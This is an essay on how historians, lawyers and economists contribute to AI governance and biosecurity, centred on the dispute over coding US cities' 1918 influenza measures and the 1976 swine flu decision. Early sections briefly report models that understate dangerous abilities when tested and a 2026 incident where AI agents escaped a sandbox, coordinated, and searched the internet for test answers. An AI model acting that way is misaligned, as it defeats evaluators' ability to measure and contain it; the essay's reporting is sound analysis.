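# What historians, lawyers, economists and other non-technical specialists contribute to AI governance and biosecurity

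## The questions that engineers and biologists cannot settle alone

AI governance and biosecurity are fields of research and policy that deal, respectively, with how societies make decisions about artificial intelligence and how they prevent and withstand disease outbreaks. Engineers and laboratory biologists do much of the work in both. Historians, lawyers, economists and other social scientists do a good part of the rest. They interpret and draft statutes, reconstruct what governments did in earlier emergencies, and estimate how much a safeguard is worth. They are often called non-technical specialists, meaning people who apply training in a discipline other than computer science, engineering or laboratory biology to the risk that advanced AI or engineered disease could kill very many people.

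Matthew Connelly, a historian of international relations and state secrecy at Columbia University, directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity as a whole, from July 2023 to January 2025. According to CSER's (2023) announcement of his appointment, he had directed the Hertog Global Strategy Initiative, a research programme on the history and future of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, from 2009 to 2013. He then led History Lab, which uses data science to study state secrecy. He had also worked on a US Department of Homeland Security team that forecast long-range threats to critical infrastructure, and had advised Senate committees on protecting national security information.

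His book *Fatal Misconception* (2008), a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion", is also relevant to the post, though less obviously. As CSER noted, it came out while experts were warning of famines, and fertility rates have fallen since. He spent years studying a disaster that did not arrive as experts predicted, so he has had some practice in asking what such forecasts are based on.

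The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on extreme risks, had given CSER the money for a five-year post. Connelly stayed for eighteen months and then returned to Columbia as vice dean for AI initiatives.

### What the terms cover

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, take their definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and distinguish existential risk from global catastrophic risk, the wider class of dangers that could do serious harm across the planet. A pandemic would be an existential catastrophe if it left too few people ever to rebuild. One that killed one person in ten everywhere would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples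 on the Great Sea of Life*, likewise describe existential catastrophe as total and irreversible.

People disagree about which dangers count as existential risks. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that biological warfare and possibly nuclear war do, but that he would rank AI with an alien landing. Much of the legal and economic work on AI is needed even if he is right, because courts and regulators still have to deal with its smaller harms.

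AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, agreements and company rules through which people decide how to build and use AI. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, uses "governance" to mean either the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, whatever their quality, or a *good* set of such processes, for instance one that is effective and legitimate. The definition in Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence* explicitly includes institutions other than governments, so a company's own rule about when to hold back a model also counts. One example of AI governance is the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. By signing it, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several other developers promised to track serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report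 2026*.

Technical AI safety is research on how to make AI systems behave as intended. Some current models can tell a test from real use and may understate a dangerous ability during the test, so researchers are looking for tests that still work on such models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes this work among its priorities. It excludes research on AI policy.

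Biosecurity means preventing outbreaks and defending against them, whether they come from nature, an accident or an attacker. It includes vaccines, diagnostic tests and trade controls. For example, a firm that makes DNA to order can check each order for genetic sequences from dangerous pathogens before shipping it, and Casper and Mindermann call for such screening worldwide.

The two fields now overlap. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

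### Questions of another kind

Some of the evidence that engineering is not enough comes from technical researchers. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not suffice unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held accountable when they do not. They judge that the science of preventing child sexual abuse material is comparatively mature, and that the field mostly lacks common standards and companies that adopt them. Part of the gap is still technical, since users can strip the safeguards out of some systems. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, but they were writing about technical research and had little professional reason to exaggerate the importance of lawyers.

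The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrates how quickly the kind of question can change. A developer was testing AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision, which should have stayed inside a sandbox, a closed test environment. Mounk told Kaplan that the agents got out and searched the internet for solutions to their test problems, coordinating with one another as they searched.

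Engineers can investigate how the AI systems got out of their sandboxes. The wording of laws and contracts determines whether the developer had to tell anyone, and how soon. Liability law determines whether it must pay the people who were harmed. An economist would want to know how large the damages must be before developers build better sandboxes. A historian could look at whether organisations have tended to disclose similar accidents, and what led them to do so.

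In DNA screening, similarly, biologists can say which sequences are dangerous, but expertise in biology is not enough to determine whether any law compels a firm to refuse an order, or whether a careful firm will lose its customers to a careless one abroad.

The most plainly legal of these questions is what a statute requires a developer to do. The EU's Code of Practice is non-binding, while the Act behind it is law, so someone has to work out how a signatory's promises may differ from its legal duties. Someone also has to decide what makes an incident "serious". The choice of words matters earlier still, when legislators draft. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that different terms for AI support different analogies with existing regulation and so affect how people write legislation. A statute on "AI agents" and a statute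 on "general-purpose models" could cover quite different companies. The companion review, *Advanced AI Governance*, covers proposals that could require a lot of drafting, from new uses of existing laws, through licences for developers, to a permanent pause in AI development and new treaties.

Treaties raise a further difficulty because science keeps advancing after they are signed. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe work by Crowley, Shang and Dando on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Advances in neuroscience may make it possible to develop new chemicals that incapacitate people without being meant to kill them. A chemist can establish what such a compound does to the brain, but deciding whether the convention forbids a police force to use it requires interpreting the treaty.

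Deciding who pays for a harm requires both lawyers and economists. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 million dollars and averts, on average, 50 million dollars of harm, of which 4 million would have fallen on the developer. Installing the safeguard gains society 40 million but loses the developer 6 million, so a developer that considers only its own accounts will leave it out. If the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, the same safeguard saves it 40 million. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat liability and insurance as ways to shape investment in safety as well as to compensate victims. Lawyers have to find or write the rule that shifts the cost to the developer, and economists have to estimate the harm averted, which is much harder than the example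 suggests when the harm in question has never happened.

There is a similar shortfall in spending on society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, because the benefits are spread so widely that no single company or ministry has much reason to pay for them. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, offered grants of up to 4 million pounds in total for safeguarding societal systems. Private investors put 33.9 billion dollars into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has since pledged 25 billion dollars to causes that include AI resilience. This narrows the gap, but nobody can yet say by how much because the pledge also covers other causes.

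Laboratory work cannot establish what happened the last time a state hid a weapons programme. The evidence is in files that officials closed to the public and in the memories of people who worked on it. Connelly told Columbia Magazine that officials had subjected children, old people and servicemen to experiments and repeatedly lied about it. Officials who lie in public may also have slanted what they put on file, so a historian has to ask who wrote each document, for whom and with what knowledge. Reasons for secrecy also vary, and Diaz (2023), in the publisher's summary of Connelly's book *The Declassification Engine* in *From the Page*, names consolidating power and hiding incompetence among the leading ones. If that is right, a "top secret" stamp is weak evidence that a file contains anything dangerous.

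Archival research cannot supply a record of an existential catastrophe, because nobody has one. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out that events so rare, or wholly without precedent, leave little data and few chances to learn. Historians therefore have to work from lesser cases, such as an epidemic that most people survived or a weapons programme that ended. Each step from a lesser case to an existential catastrophe is an inference that others can reasonably reject.

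Some questions also need more than one discipline. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk that AI is a poor subject for very narrow specialists, because anyone who studies its economics will soon be asking about political institutions and public opinion. Research centres seem to have reached a similar view. The mission statement in Fundit's *Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists political science, computer science, economics, law and philosophy as the disciplines the organisation uses. Assigning statutes to lawyers, costs to economists and hidden programmes to historians is therefore only a starting point. A good answer on liability for an AI accident, for example, needs at least an engineer, a lawyer and an economist who can understand one another.

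### Disciplinary method and general skills

Historians, lawyers and economists can contribute to these fields by applying the methods of their disciplines, such as testing a set of records, interpreting a treaty or building an economic model. They can also use skills that many educated people have, such as writing clearly, managing a team or negotiating.

Most senior posts call for both scholarly expertise and practical skills. *Director (Fixed term)*, CSER's advertisement for Connelly's successor when he left Cambridge, required an international research record and a doctorate in a relevant specialist subject, without naming one. It also required skill in communication, planning, fundraising and collaboration with outside partners. Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the centre, had praised Connelly for his historian's perspective and his long involvement in policy.

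A rough test of whether a contribution depends on a specialist's training is whether a capable person from another discipline could have made it. If a lawyer chairs a meeting between two AI companies and keeps it civil, a diplomat or an engineer with the right temperament could have done as well. If the same lawyer notices that a draft duty to report incidents would not apply to models used only inside the company, the lawyer is using legal training. Some cases are less clear. According to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Claire Craig, who studied how the British government communicates risk, observed that politicians worry about having failed to act when they should have, while scientists worry more about reporting a finding that is not robust. Someone who carries advice from one group to the other has to know this. A social scientist could study it properly, though a good civil servant probably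 learns it on the job.

The chapters that follow are mostly about disciplinary method. General skills may well matter as much to how a policy turns out, but they are not specific to history, law or economics. A method can also be inspected. A second historian can go back to the documents the first one used, check what was done with them, and find any mistakes.

"Non-technical" is a loose label for these specialists. Economists use mathematical models and statistics in much of their work, and some historians also do quantitative research. Clare Hall, a Cambridge college, lists a 2020 paper that Connelly co-wrote in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* on the automated detection of events in declassified diplomatic documents. Other historians in the field work differently. Thomas Moynihan, whom Big Think describes as a research affiliate of CSER, studies how worldviews change and wrote *X-Risk*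 (2020), a book on how people discovered that humanity could go extinct.

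## Testing the sources: what American cities did in the 1918 influenza pandemic

In source criticism, historians ask who made a record, for whom, why and on what knowledge. They apply it to numbers as well as to secret files. In late October 1918, new influenza cases in Milwaukee were falling, but health officials warned the public not to relax. They said some eastern cities had seen a similar fall and later learned that their doctors had been too busy to send in reports. A fall in reported cases can therefore mean that the epidemic is ending or that doctors are overwhelmed, and case counts alone don't show which. Three economists, Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), used a newspaper article containing this warning in their study of the epidemic, *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*.

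The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1919 killed some 40 to 50 million people, and perhaps more, including at least 550,000 in the United States. Doctors had no effective vaccine or treatment beyond good nursing. Cities relied instead on nonpharmaceutical interventions, which are measures against an epidemic other than drugs or vaccines, such as closing schools. The federal government had no plan for them to follow, so local officials decided what to close and when, and their choices varied widely. Comparing the results across cities gives people planning for the next pandemic about as close to an experiment as the historical record offers.

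### From newspapers to numbers

A team of medical historians at the University of Michigan and scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried to measure the results of that accidental experiment. Their paper, *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007), compared 43 cities over the 24 weeks from 8 September 1918 to 22 February 1919. They took weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza from a Census Bureau bulletin and subtracted the number expected based on the years 1910 to 1916. This left 115,340 excess deaths, or 500 per 100,000 inhabitants.

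Establishing what each city did was harder. The team gathered 1,144 sources, including health department bulletins, state and federal reports and 86 newspapers, and read at least two high-circulation dailies for every city. They sorted the measures into school closures, bans on public gatherings, and isolation of the sick or quarantine of people who may have caught the disease from them. Then they marked each measure in each city as "on" or "off" for every part of the period. A measure counted as on only if the authorities legally enforced it and it affected a large part of the population, so voluntary quarantine did not count.

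Comparing 43 cities probably requires coding of this kind, but it loses a lot of information. A quarantine that inspectors enforced door to door gets the same code as one that existed mainly in the health commissioner's press statements, unless the person reading the newspapers can tell them apart.

The team used these dates to calculate each city's response time, the number of days from when its death rate passed twice the normal level to when it took its first measure. Philadelphia passed that level on 25 September and acted on 3 October, so its response time is +8. New York acted on 18 September, eleven days before it passed that level, so its response time is −11.

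Cities that responded earlier tended to have fewer deaths over the whole period, but the relation was fairly loose, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.37. This coefficient compares the order of the cities from fastest to slowest with their order from lowest to highest death rate. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median was 451 excess deaths per 100,000 inhabitants in the faster half of the cities and 580 in the slower half. Cities that kept their measures in place longer also tended to have fewer deaths (r = −0.39). Grand Rapids, Michigan, had the lowest death rate of all 43 cities although it waited 17 days to act, and Markel and colleagues acknowledge it as an exception.

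They also report a much stronger correlation, of −0.74, between response time and the time a city took to reach its peak in deaths. I would not put much weight on it, because the team counted the time to the peak from the date of the first measure. If a city acts a week earlier, that interval grows by a week even if the measure does nothing. When the team later moved the date of Chicago's first measure by five days, Chicago's time to peak fell from 25 days to 20. The correlation with total deaths does not have this problem, and it matters most for policy.

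### Barry's objection

In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007), the historian John Barry disputed two of the 43 response times. He began with New York, which had kept its schools open and still had the lowest death rate on the eastern seaboard. Markel and colleagues credited the city with an early and "rigidly enforced" regime of isolation and quarantine. Barry had also believed in this quarantine and had included it in *The Great Influenza* (2004), his well-known history of the pandemic. He changed his mind after the book came out, when he looked into why New York had done relatively well.

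In an exchange of letters in *JAMA*, the medical journal that had published the study, Markel's team defended the quarantine by citing the *New York Times*, a September 1918 news item in *JAMA*, and Barry's book. Barry traced all three to one man, Royal Copeland, the city's health commissioner. The *Times* had quoted Copeland without doing its own reporting on the matter, the *JAMA* item had repeated his published comments, and Barry's own book had relied on both.

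Barry then checked the New York health department's own records. He found no mention of quarantine in the board of health's minutes during the epidemic, or in the department's weekly, monthly and annual reports, which were so detailed that they listed the number of laboratory flasks washed by staff. Health departments in cities that did impose a quarantine recorded how many inspectors took part and how many homes they visited, but New York's left no such figures.

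A historian who suspects that a witness said something untrue also has to ask why. Barry's answer was that Copeland did not want to look weaker than Jersey City, just across the Hudson, which imposed a quarantine on the day New York merely made influenza a reportable disease. The country was also at war, and officials everywhere were playing down the epidemic to keep up morale. Barry added that Copeland was a homeopath who owed his job to Tammany Hall, the Democratic political machine that ran the city.

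Finally, in October 1918 Copeland and his deputy Louis Harris, who was in charge of quarantine, gave talks to New York doctors, which the *New York Medical Journal* printed. They described the measures the department had taken during the outbreak, including public education, enforcement of the rules against spitting, staggered business hours and the closing of some unsanitary theatres, but did not list quarantine or isolation among them. Barry thought this decisive, because doctors treating the epidemic's victims would have known at once if Copeland had invented a quarantine.

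His objection about Chicago was simpler. Markel and colleagues had given the city a response time of −2, which tied it for third among the 43. Barry wrote that, according to the Chicago health department's own report, two things happened on that day: the state banned public funerals and the city told teachers to inspect schoolchildren. The city did not close its theatres, cabarets and dance halls until day +19, when deaths were at their peak, and it never closed its schools.

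Barry had looked at only two cities, which he knew well, and said he could not judge the other 41. He supported many of the measures policymakers were considering, and he acknowledged that errors in the data did not disprove the hypothesis that such measures had worked. But he wondered whether mistakes about two of the fastest cities to respond might be enough to make the correlations statistically insignificant.

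### The reply

Markel's team answered at length in January 2008 in *A Commentary on the JAMA Study's Interpretation of the Influenza Experiences*, published on the CDC's website. Their best argument is legal. Barry had said that making a disease reportable does nothing in itself to control it, but they pointed out that New York's Sanitary Code attached duties to reportable diseases. Once the board of health made influenza reportable on 17 September, section 89 of the code required every physician who found an infectious patient to ensure that the patient was isolated and quarantined. The department wrote to doctors the next day to remind them. On this reading, the minutes do record a quarantine order, but this is clear only when they are read alongside the code.

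I find this hard to dismiss, but section 89 has a loophole. A physician could instead "take such other action" as the department's regulations required, so how strict the duty was in practice depended on those regulations and how Copeland's staff applied them.

The team offered further evidence that people acted on the order. Several newspapers besides the *Times* reported isolation and quarantine. Department staff checked death certificates to see whether doctors had been reporting their cases. Hospital superintendents worried that they would run out of isolation beds, and some private doctors put home-made quarantine placards on their patients' doors. Most of the newspaper reports probably do not resolve Barry's point about Copeland, since he could have been the source for those too. The placards are better evidence, because Copeland mentioned them only to tell the *Times* that doctors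 need not bother with them, and he had no obvious reason to make up a practice he was discouraging.

Barry and Markel's team disagree about what Copeland meant in his talks to doctors. Copeland said it was doubtful that the epidemic would shrink much even if it were possible "to confine every person to his or her home". Barry took this as a dismissal of quarantine. Markel's team replied that the sentence literally refers to confining the whole population, and that Copeland could still have favoured isolating the sick. They attributed his silence about quarantine to his need for cooperation from private doctors, who had feared since New York made tuberculosis reportable in 1897 that public health rules would cost them paying patients. Copeland may therefore have had a motive to exaggerate quarantine to reporters and a motive to keep quiet about it to doctors, so neither set of statements can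 be taken at face value.

The reply corrects Barry on some points of fact. Harris's talk and the Chicago report, which he had said were missing from the study's bibliography, are both there, the Chicago report under another title. The reply's complaint about his treatment of Copeland is also fair. Copeland had a medical degree from the University of Michigan's homeopathic school, with the usual scientific training, and his membership of Tammany Hall is not evidence that he lied about influenza. The rivalry with Jersey City is a plausible guess, but Barry produced no document in which Copeland or anyone around him mentions it.

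Markel's team were less convincing about the lack of any mention of quarantine or isolation in the department's records. They answered that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but that depends on whether the record keepers would have written such measures down. A department that counted its clean flasks would very likely have counted the homes its own inspectors quarantined. It would have had much less to record if private doctors were quietly telling families to keep a patient in a separate room. The lack of any mention is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large quarantine run by the city, but hardly any evidence against isolation by doctors under a general legal duty.

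The team's own evidence also supports roughly this conclusion. In the original paper, they wrote that contacts of the sick typically stayed at home behind an official placard, but the placards in their reply were made by private doctors. In the last week of September, Copeland told hospital superintendents that a "modified quarantine" would do, and let them put influenza patients in general wards if there was enough space between the beds. New York seems to have legally required influenza patients to be isolated, and some people complied, but nobody has shown that the city had a rigidly enforced quarantine. Whether to count that as "on" is a judgement call, but the study's own rule required legal enforcement affecting much of the population, so there is a decent case for "off".

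The study's date for Chicago looks plainly too early. The order of 26 September limited funerals for people who had died of influenza to the immediate family, two days before the city's death rate doubled. It cannot have affected a large part of the population. The team defended the date as the start of a gathering ban, but they also reran the analysis without it. They moved the general ban to 17 October and counted a 1 October order to isolate the sick as Chicago's first measure. This gave a response time of +3 days, and the correlation with total deaths went from 0.37 to 0.35. They did not rerun the analysis with New York changed.

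The response could also be dated from Chicago's closure of its dance halls on 12 October or its theatres on 15 October, which would make the response time +14 or +17. The defensible response times range from the team's +3 to Barry's +19, and the +3 depends on whether anyone enforced an isolation order.

### What two entries can do

The seven largest cities in the study show how much can depend on such decisions. The figures are those that Markel and colleagues published.

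| City | Response time (days) | Excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | −11 | 452 |
| Chicago | −2 | 373 |
| Cleveland | −2 | 474 |
| St Louis | +1 | 358 |
| Philadelphia | +8 | 748 |
| Baltimore | +10 | 559 |
| Boston | +13 | 710 |

The fast cities are all in the lower part of the range for deaths, and the slow ones are all in the upper part. The rank correlation is about 0.61.

Now suppose that Barry is right on both counts. Chicago moves to +19, and New York drops out because nobody can date its first measure. The remaining six, from fastest to slowest, are Cleveland, St Louis, Philadelphia, Baltimore, Boston and Chicago. From fewest deaths to most, they are St Louis, Chicago, Cleveland, Baltimore, Boston and Philadelphia. The positions in the two lists differ by 2 for Cleveland, 1 for St Louis, 3 for Philadelphia, 0 for Baltimore and Boston, and 4 for Chicago. Spearman's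 formula squares these differences and adds them up, which gives 4 + 1 + 9 + 0 + 0 + 16 = 30. With n cities and no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)). Here it is 1 − 180/210, or about 0.14, which leaves very little of the relation.

This is an illustration on a tiny sample, chosen for size, and not a re-analysis of the 43 cities. In this sample, New York barely affects the correlation, while the date for Chicago can change it greatly, although both sides wrote far more about New York's quarantine than about Chicago's theatres. Dropping New York and leaving Chicago at −2 raises the correlation slightly, to 0.64. Keeping New York and moving only Chicago to +19 lowers it to 0.18. With the +3 that Markel's team proposed for Chicago, it stays at 0.61.

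The small sample also exaggerates how much Barry's two changes weaken the correlation. Making them to the full published table, which leaves 42 cities, lowers it from 0.37 to about 0.28. Whether this is still statistically significant depends on the test. The published P value of 0.008 (the chance of a correlation at least this strong if response time and deaths were unrelated) matches a one-sided test, which tests only whether early action helps. On that test, the lower correlation has a P value of about 0.04, still under the usual threshold of 0.05. On the more common two-sided test, which also allows for early action doing harm, the P value is about 0.07, just over the threshold. Two errors could therefore push the finding to the edge of significance, if both really were errors and Barry's late date for Chicago is right.

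A statistician with only the finished table could have done all of this arithmetic but would have had no reason to. Chicago's −2 looks plausible because the city apparently acted early and had few deaths, as the hypothesis predicts. Someone checking the table for suspicious values would pick out Grand Rapids or St Paul, which are far from the trend and which nobody has shown to be miscoded. Errors that agree with the hypothesis are very hard to find from the data alone. Barry found this one because he knew what Chicago's health department had said about the city's epidemic and asked where the *New York Times* had got its story.

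Barry could check the team's dates only for cities he already knew. The 76-page bibliography lists 1,144 sources but, as he complained, does not show which ones support a given date in a given city. The team's reply gives this information for New York and Chicago, in notes citing individual newspaper articles. Similar notes for all 43 cities would have let other historians check the rest.

### The economists return to 1918

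COVID-19 prompted economists to study the same cities again. Correia and colleagues started from Markel's data and added more cities, collecting some of the dates by hand from local newspapers. Of the 46 cities for which they had figures on both measures and deaths, they compared the 18 that were above the median in both the speed and the intensity of their measures with the other 28. The 18 strict cities acted on average a day and a half after their death rate had doubled, while the others acted after twelve days.

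Correia and colleagues estimate that peak mortality was about 50% lower in the strict cities and total excess mortality 24% to 34% lower. This difference makes sense if the measures mainly slowed the spread of the disease. Slower spread lowers the peak because infections occur over more weeks, but it reduces total deaths only if fewer people catch the disease or hospitals can take better care of those who do.

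Economists agree more about how the measures affected peak mortality than about how they affected total mortality. Correia and colleagues note that they find larger and more robust reductions in total mortality than earlier work by Karen Clay and colleagues and by Robert Barro. A study of these cities can find a clearly flatter curve but an effect on total deaths too small to distinguish from zero. The result seems to depend heavily on how a study quantifies the measures. Correia and colleagues find the most robust reductions in cities that acted both quickly and aggressively, so a study that looks at speed or duration separately could well find smaller ones.

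Geography is a problem for all of these studies. The deadly autumn wave began around Boston and moved broadly from east to west. Officials in western cities had read about Boston by the time the disease reached them, so they acted sooner. Residents also had time to become careful on their own, and the virus may have weakened as it spread. Either could make early measures look more effective than they were. Correia and colleagues checked that their results held up when they controlled for longitude and the date the disease arrived, and when they left out the westernmost cities.

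They also looked for differences that geography cannot explain, and found some by reading newspapers much as a historian would. Minneapolis and St Paul lie across the Mississippi from each other, and influenza reached them at about the same time. Their health commissioners disagreed about closures. Minneapolis shut its schools and banned gatherings in October, while St Paul stayed largely open into November. Markel's table lists 267 excess deaths per 100,000 for Minneapolis and 413 for St Paul. One pair of cities is weak evidence, but the difference in policy came from a disagreement between officials, which is closer to chance than a city's distance from Boston.

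The economists mainly wanted to know whether closures had damaged business. Correia and colleagues built a monthly index of business disruption for each city from *Bradstreet's*, a trade journal, and found that disruption rose by similar amounts in strict and lenient cities. Census figures for manufacturing showed no sign that strict cities did worse in the following years, and the economists say they can at least rule out a large relative decline. Closures may have made little difference because fear of the virus was already keeping customers away. According to newspaper reports, theatre owners told the board of health at a meeting in San Francisco in October 1918 that this fear had already reduced audiences, cutting takings at one theatre by 40%. They supported a general closure because they had little business left to lose.

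An earlier version, from 2020, reported that cities with stricter measures grew faster after the pandemic. Andrew Lilley, Matthew Lilley and Gianluca Rinaldi objected that same year that these cities had already been growing faster before it. Once they allowed for the earlier trend, the estimated effect was close to zero and too imprecise to rule out either a substantial benefit or substantial harm. The 2022 version reports only that the measures did not make things worse.

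By contrast, *The medium term impact of non pharmaceutical interventions* (Chapelle, 2020) followed 43 cities into later years and found significantly more deaths after 1918 in those that had applied their measures intensively. Chapelle suggests that people the measures had protected from infection had less immunity afterwards. If so, some of the lives that closures seemed to save within 24 weeks were lost later. Markel's study stops in February 1919 and could not have detected this effect, so it would be worth checking how well Chapelle's finding holds up.

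### From the archive to official guidance

In February 2007, six months before the study was published, the CDC issued planning guidance that recommended early, layered use of nondrug measures in a severe influenza pandemic. CIDRAP News, in *Authors defend study of nondrug measures in 1918 pandemic* (2008), reported that Markel's findings had a major influence on the guidance. Michael Osterholm, who directed the research centre that ran the news service, called the study the guidance's core support in his introduction to Barry's commentary. Markel's team described it as one of several supports, alongside computer simulations and two smaller studies of 1918 that reached similar conclusions. American officials had planned around the memory of 1918 before, in the swine flu decision of 1976.

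The questions one asks about Copeland apply here too. The CDC paid for the study, employed two of its authors, relied on the findings in its guidance, and published the authors' defence on its website. The paper disclosed the funding and the authors' posts, and none of this shows that anyone distorted a date. But the people best placed to check the coding had little reason to want it to be wrong. Osterholm, who had no stake in the study and very much hoped that such measures would work, thought Barry had the stronger argument. He worried that health officials would lose the public's trust in the next pandemic if they overstated what they knew.

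Economists who studied 1918 in light of COVID-19 were wary of applying its lessons directly. Correia and colleagues point out that the 1918 virus was much deadlier than COVID-19, especially to people of working age, so the economic case for suppressing the 1918 virus was probably stronger. Chapelle considers it difficult to infer anything about COVID-19 from an influenza epidemic because the viruses are so different. The measures differed too. Few American cities closed ordinary shops and factories in 1918, and St Louis, which did, kept them shut for four days. The usual combination of closed schools and banned gatherings lasted a median of four weeks and at most ten, so these cities provide no direct evidence about closing schools for a year.

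## Reasoning from precedent: nuclear weapons, swine flu and AI

In March 1976 the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population against a strain of influenza that had killed one soldier. Many of the people involved had the 1918 influenza pandemic in mind and used it as a historical analogue, a past case for reasoning about a present one. Much of the argument about AI governance also relies on historical analogues, usually nuclear weapons.

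Two Harvard professors, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, taught officials to reason from precedent with fewer mistakes. They set out their method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). An official starts by sorting beliefs about the situation into columns for what is known, unclear and presumed. If a past case comes to mind, the official lists its likenesses to the present and its differences from it, preferably before anyone argues from it. The official then works out when the issue began, when it changed, and who has cared about it and why. Neustadt and May borrowed a rule for this step from the head of a supermarket chain, who asked his managers "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?"

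In the last step, the official tests the presumptions by asking what new evidence would change them, and by when it would have to arrive. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after a doctor who asked a version of it in 1976 and got no answer.

### Fort Dix and the memory of 1918

Neustadt knew about the doctor because he had already studied the swine flu programme. In February 1977 Joseph Califano, the new Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, asked him and the physician Harvey Fineberg to reconstruct it and draw lessons. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) draws on official files, press reports and interviews. For any meeting that several people had attended, they tried to get accounts from at least three of them. The study's weakness as a source is that Califano had just decided to replace David Sencer, the CDC director who had pushed for the programme,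 and everyone knew by then that the pandemic had not come. But Neustadt and Fineberg let four of the main participants comment on a draft, and they rejected the popular suspicion that President Ford had wanted the programme for electoral reasons.

The outbreak began in January 1976 among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. By early March, doctors knew of one death and thirteen sick men, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Health officials looked for it in the rest of New Jersey, in other army camps and abroad, and found nobody else who had caught it from another person. On 10 March, CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met to decide what to do. The official study contains enough facts to fill in Neustadt and May's three columns for that meeting, although the columns did not exist at the time.

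| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| The virus had passed between people at Fort Dix | Whether it would spread outside the camp | A new strain of this kind leads to a pandemic |
| Nobody had found such spread anywhere else | Whether it had already died out in humans | Pandemics come about every ten or eleven years |
| People under 50 probably had no immunity | How severe it would be, which no laboratory could test | The vaccine would be safe, and one dose would be enough |
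| Manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks | Whether crowded recruits were a special case | Waiting for a second outbreak would be too late |

The outbreak at Fort Dix did resemble 1918. The virus seemed to be related to the one that had caused that pandemic, it spread between people, and it had turned up among young soldiers. But there were also important differences. Many victims in 1918 had died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors could by now treat with antibiotics. The virus had been mild when people last caught it, in the 1920s, and an ordinary strain soon crowded it out at Fort Dix. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were also possible analogues, and both had been far milder than 1918.

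Committee members knew much of this. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they revealed these figures only later, in interviews. To estimate the chance of a pandemic as severe as the one in 1918, they needed to multiply that figure by the chance that a pandemic would be that severe. The result would be 4% if both chances were 20%, and one in 2,500 if both were 2%.

These odds disappeared as the advice went up through the government. Sencer's memorandum, finished three days after the meeting, called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and gave the 1918 death toll near the start. On 15 March David Mathews, Califano's predecessor, wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and was projected to kill a million Americans. He seems to have got this number by doubling the 1918 toll, since the population had doubled.

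Family stories had helped. When a deputy described the threat at Mathews's staff meeting that morning, people began telling stories about 1918. Theodore Cooper, the department's senior health official, had heard about the epidemic from his father, a physician. Mathews also sent colleagues and the president copies of Alfred Crosby's new history of the pandemic. The book was serious history, but the recipients were about to make a decision, and nobody had given them a list of the differences between 1918 and their own situation.

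### Alexander's question

Russell Alexander, a committee member from the University of Washington's school of public health, was reluctant to inject 200 million people with anything unless they needed it. According to a journalist who was there, he asked at what point in the course of the disease and the preparations the government would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. Nobody answered, and Sencer, who was chairing, did not press the point.

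Neustadt and Fineberg regard the failure to separate the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it as the great missed opportunity. Only the first had a real deadline, because manufacturers had to buy eggs to grow the vaccine in, but Sencer's memorandum combined the two decisions and set the same two-week deadline for both. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred the government to make the vaccine but wait to inject it until some agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

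Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling the day before the meeting and had reasonable grounds for rejecting it. A vaccine takes about two weeks to protect someone, while influenza makes people ill within days and can cross a country by plane. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. The programme's record makes that look optimistic. In its best week it reached 6.4 million people, and at that rate 200 million would have taken about seven months. A visible epidemic would surely have made everyone work faster, though nobody can say by how much. So Alexander's question was hard to answer, but an agreed answer would have given officials something to compare events with.

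By July 1976, there had been no new swine flu cases for months, and most specialists thought the danger was falling every week. President Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. This was accurate, but without an earlier estimate he could not say that the probability had fallen. Ford decided to continue the vaccination program.

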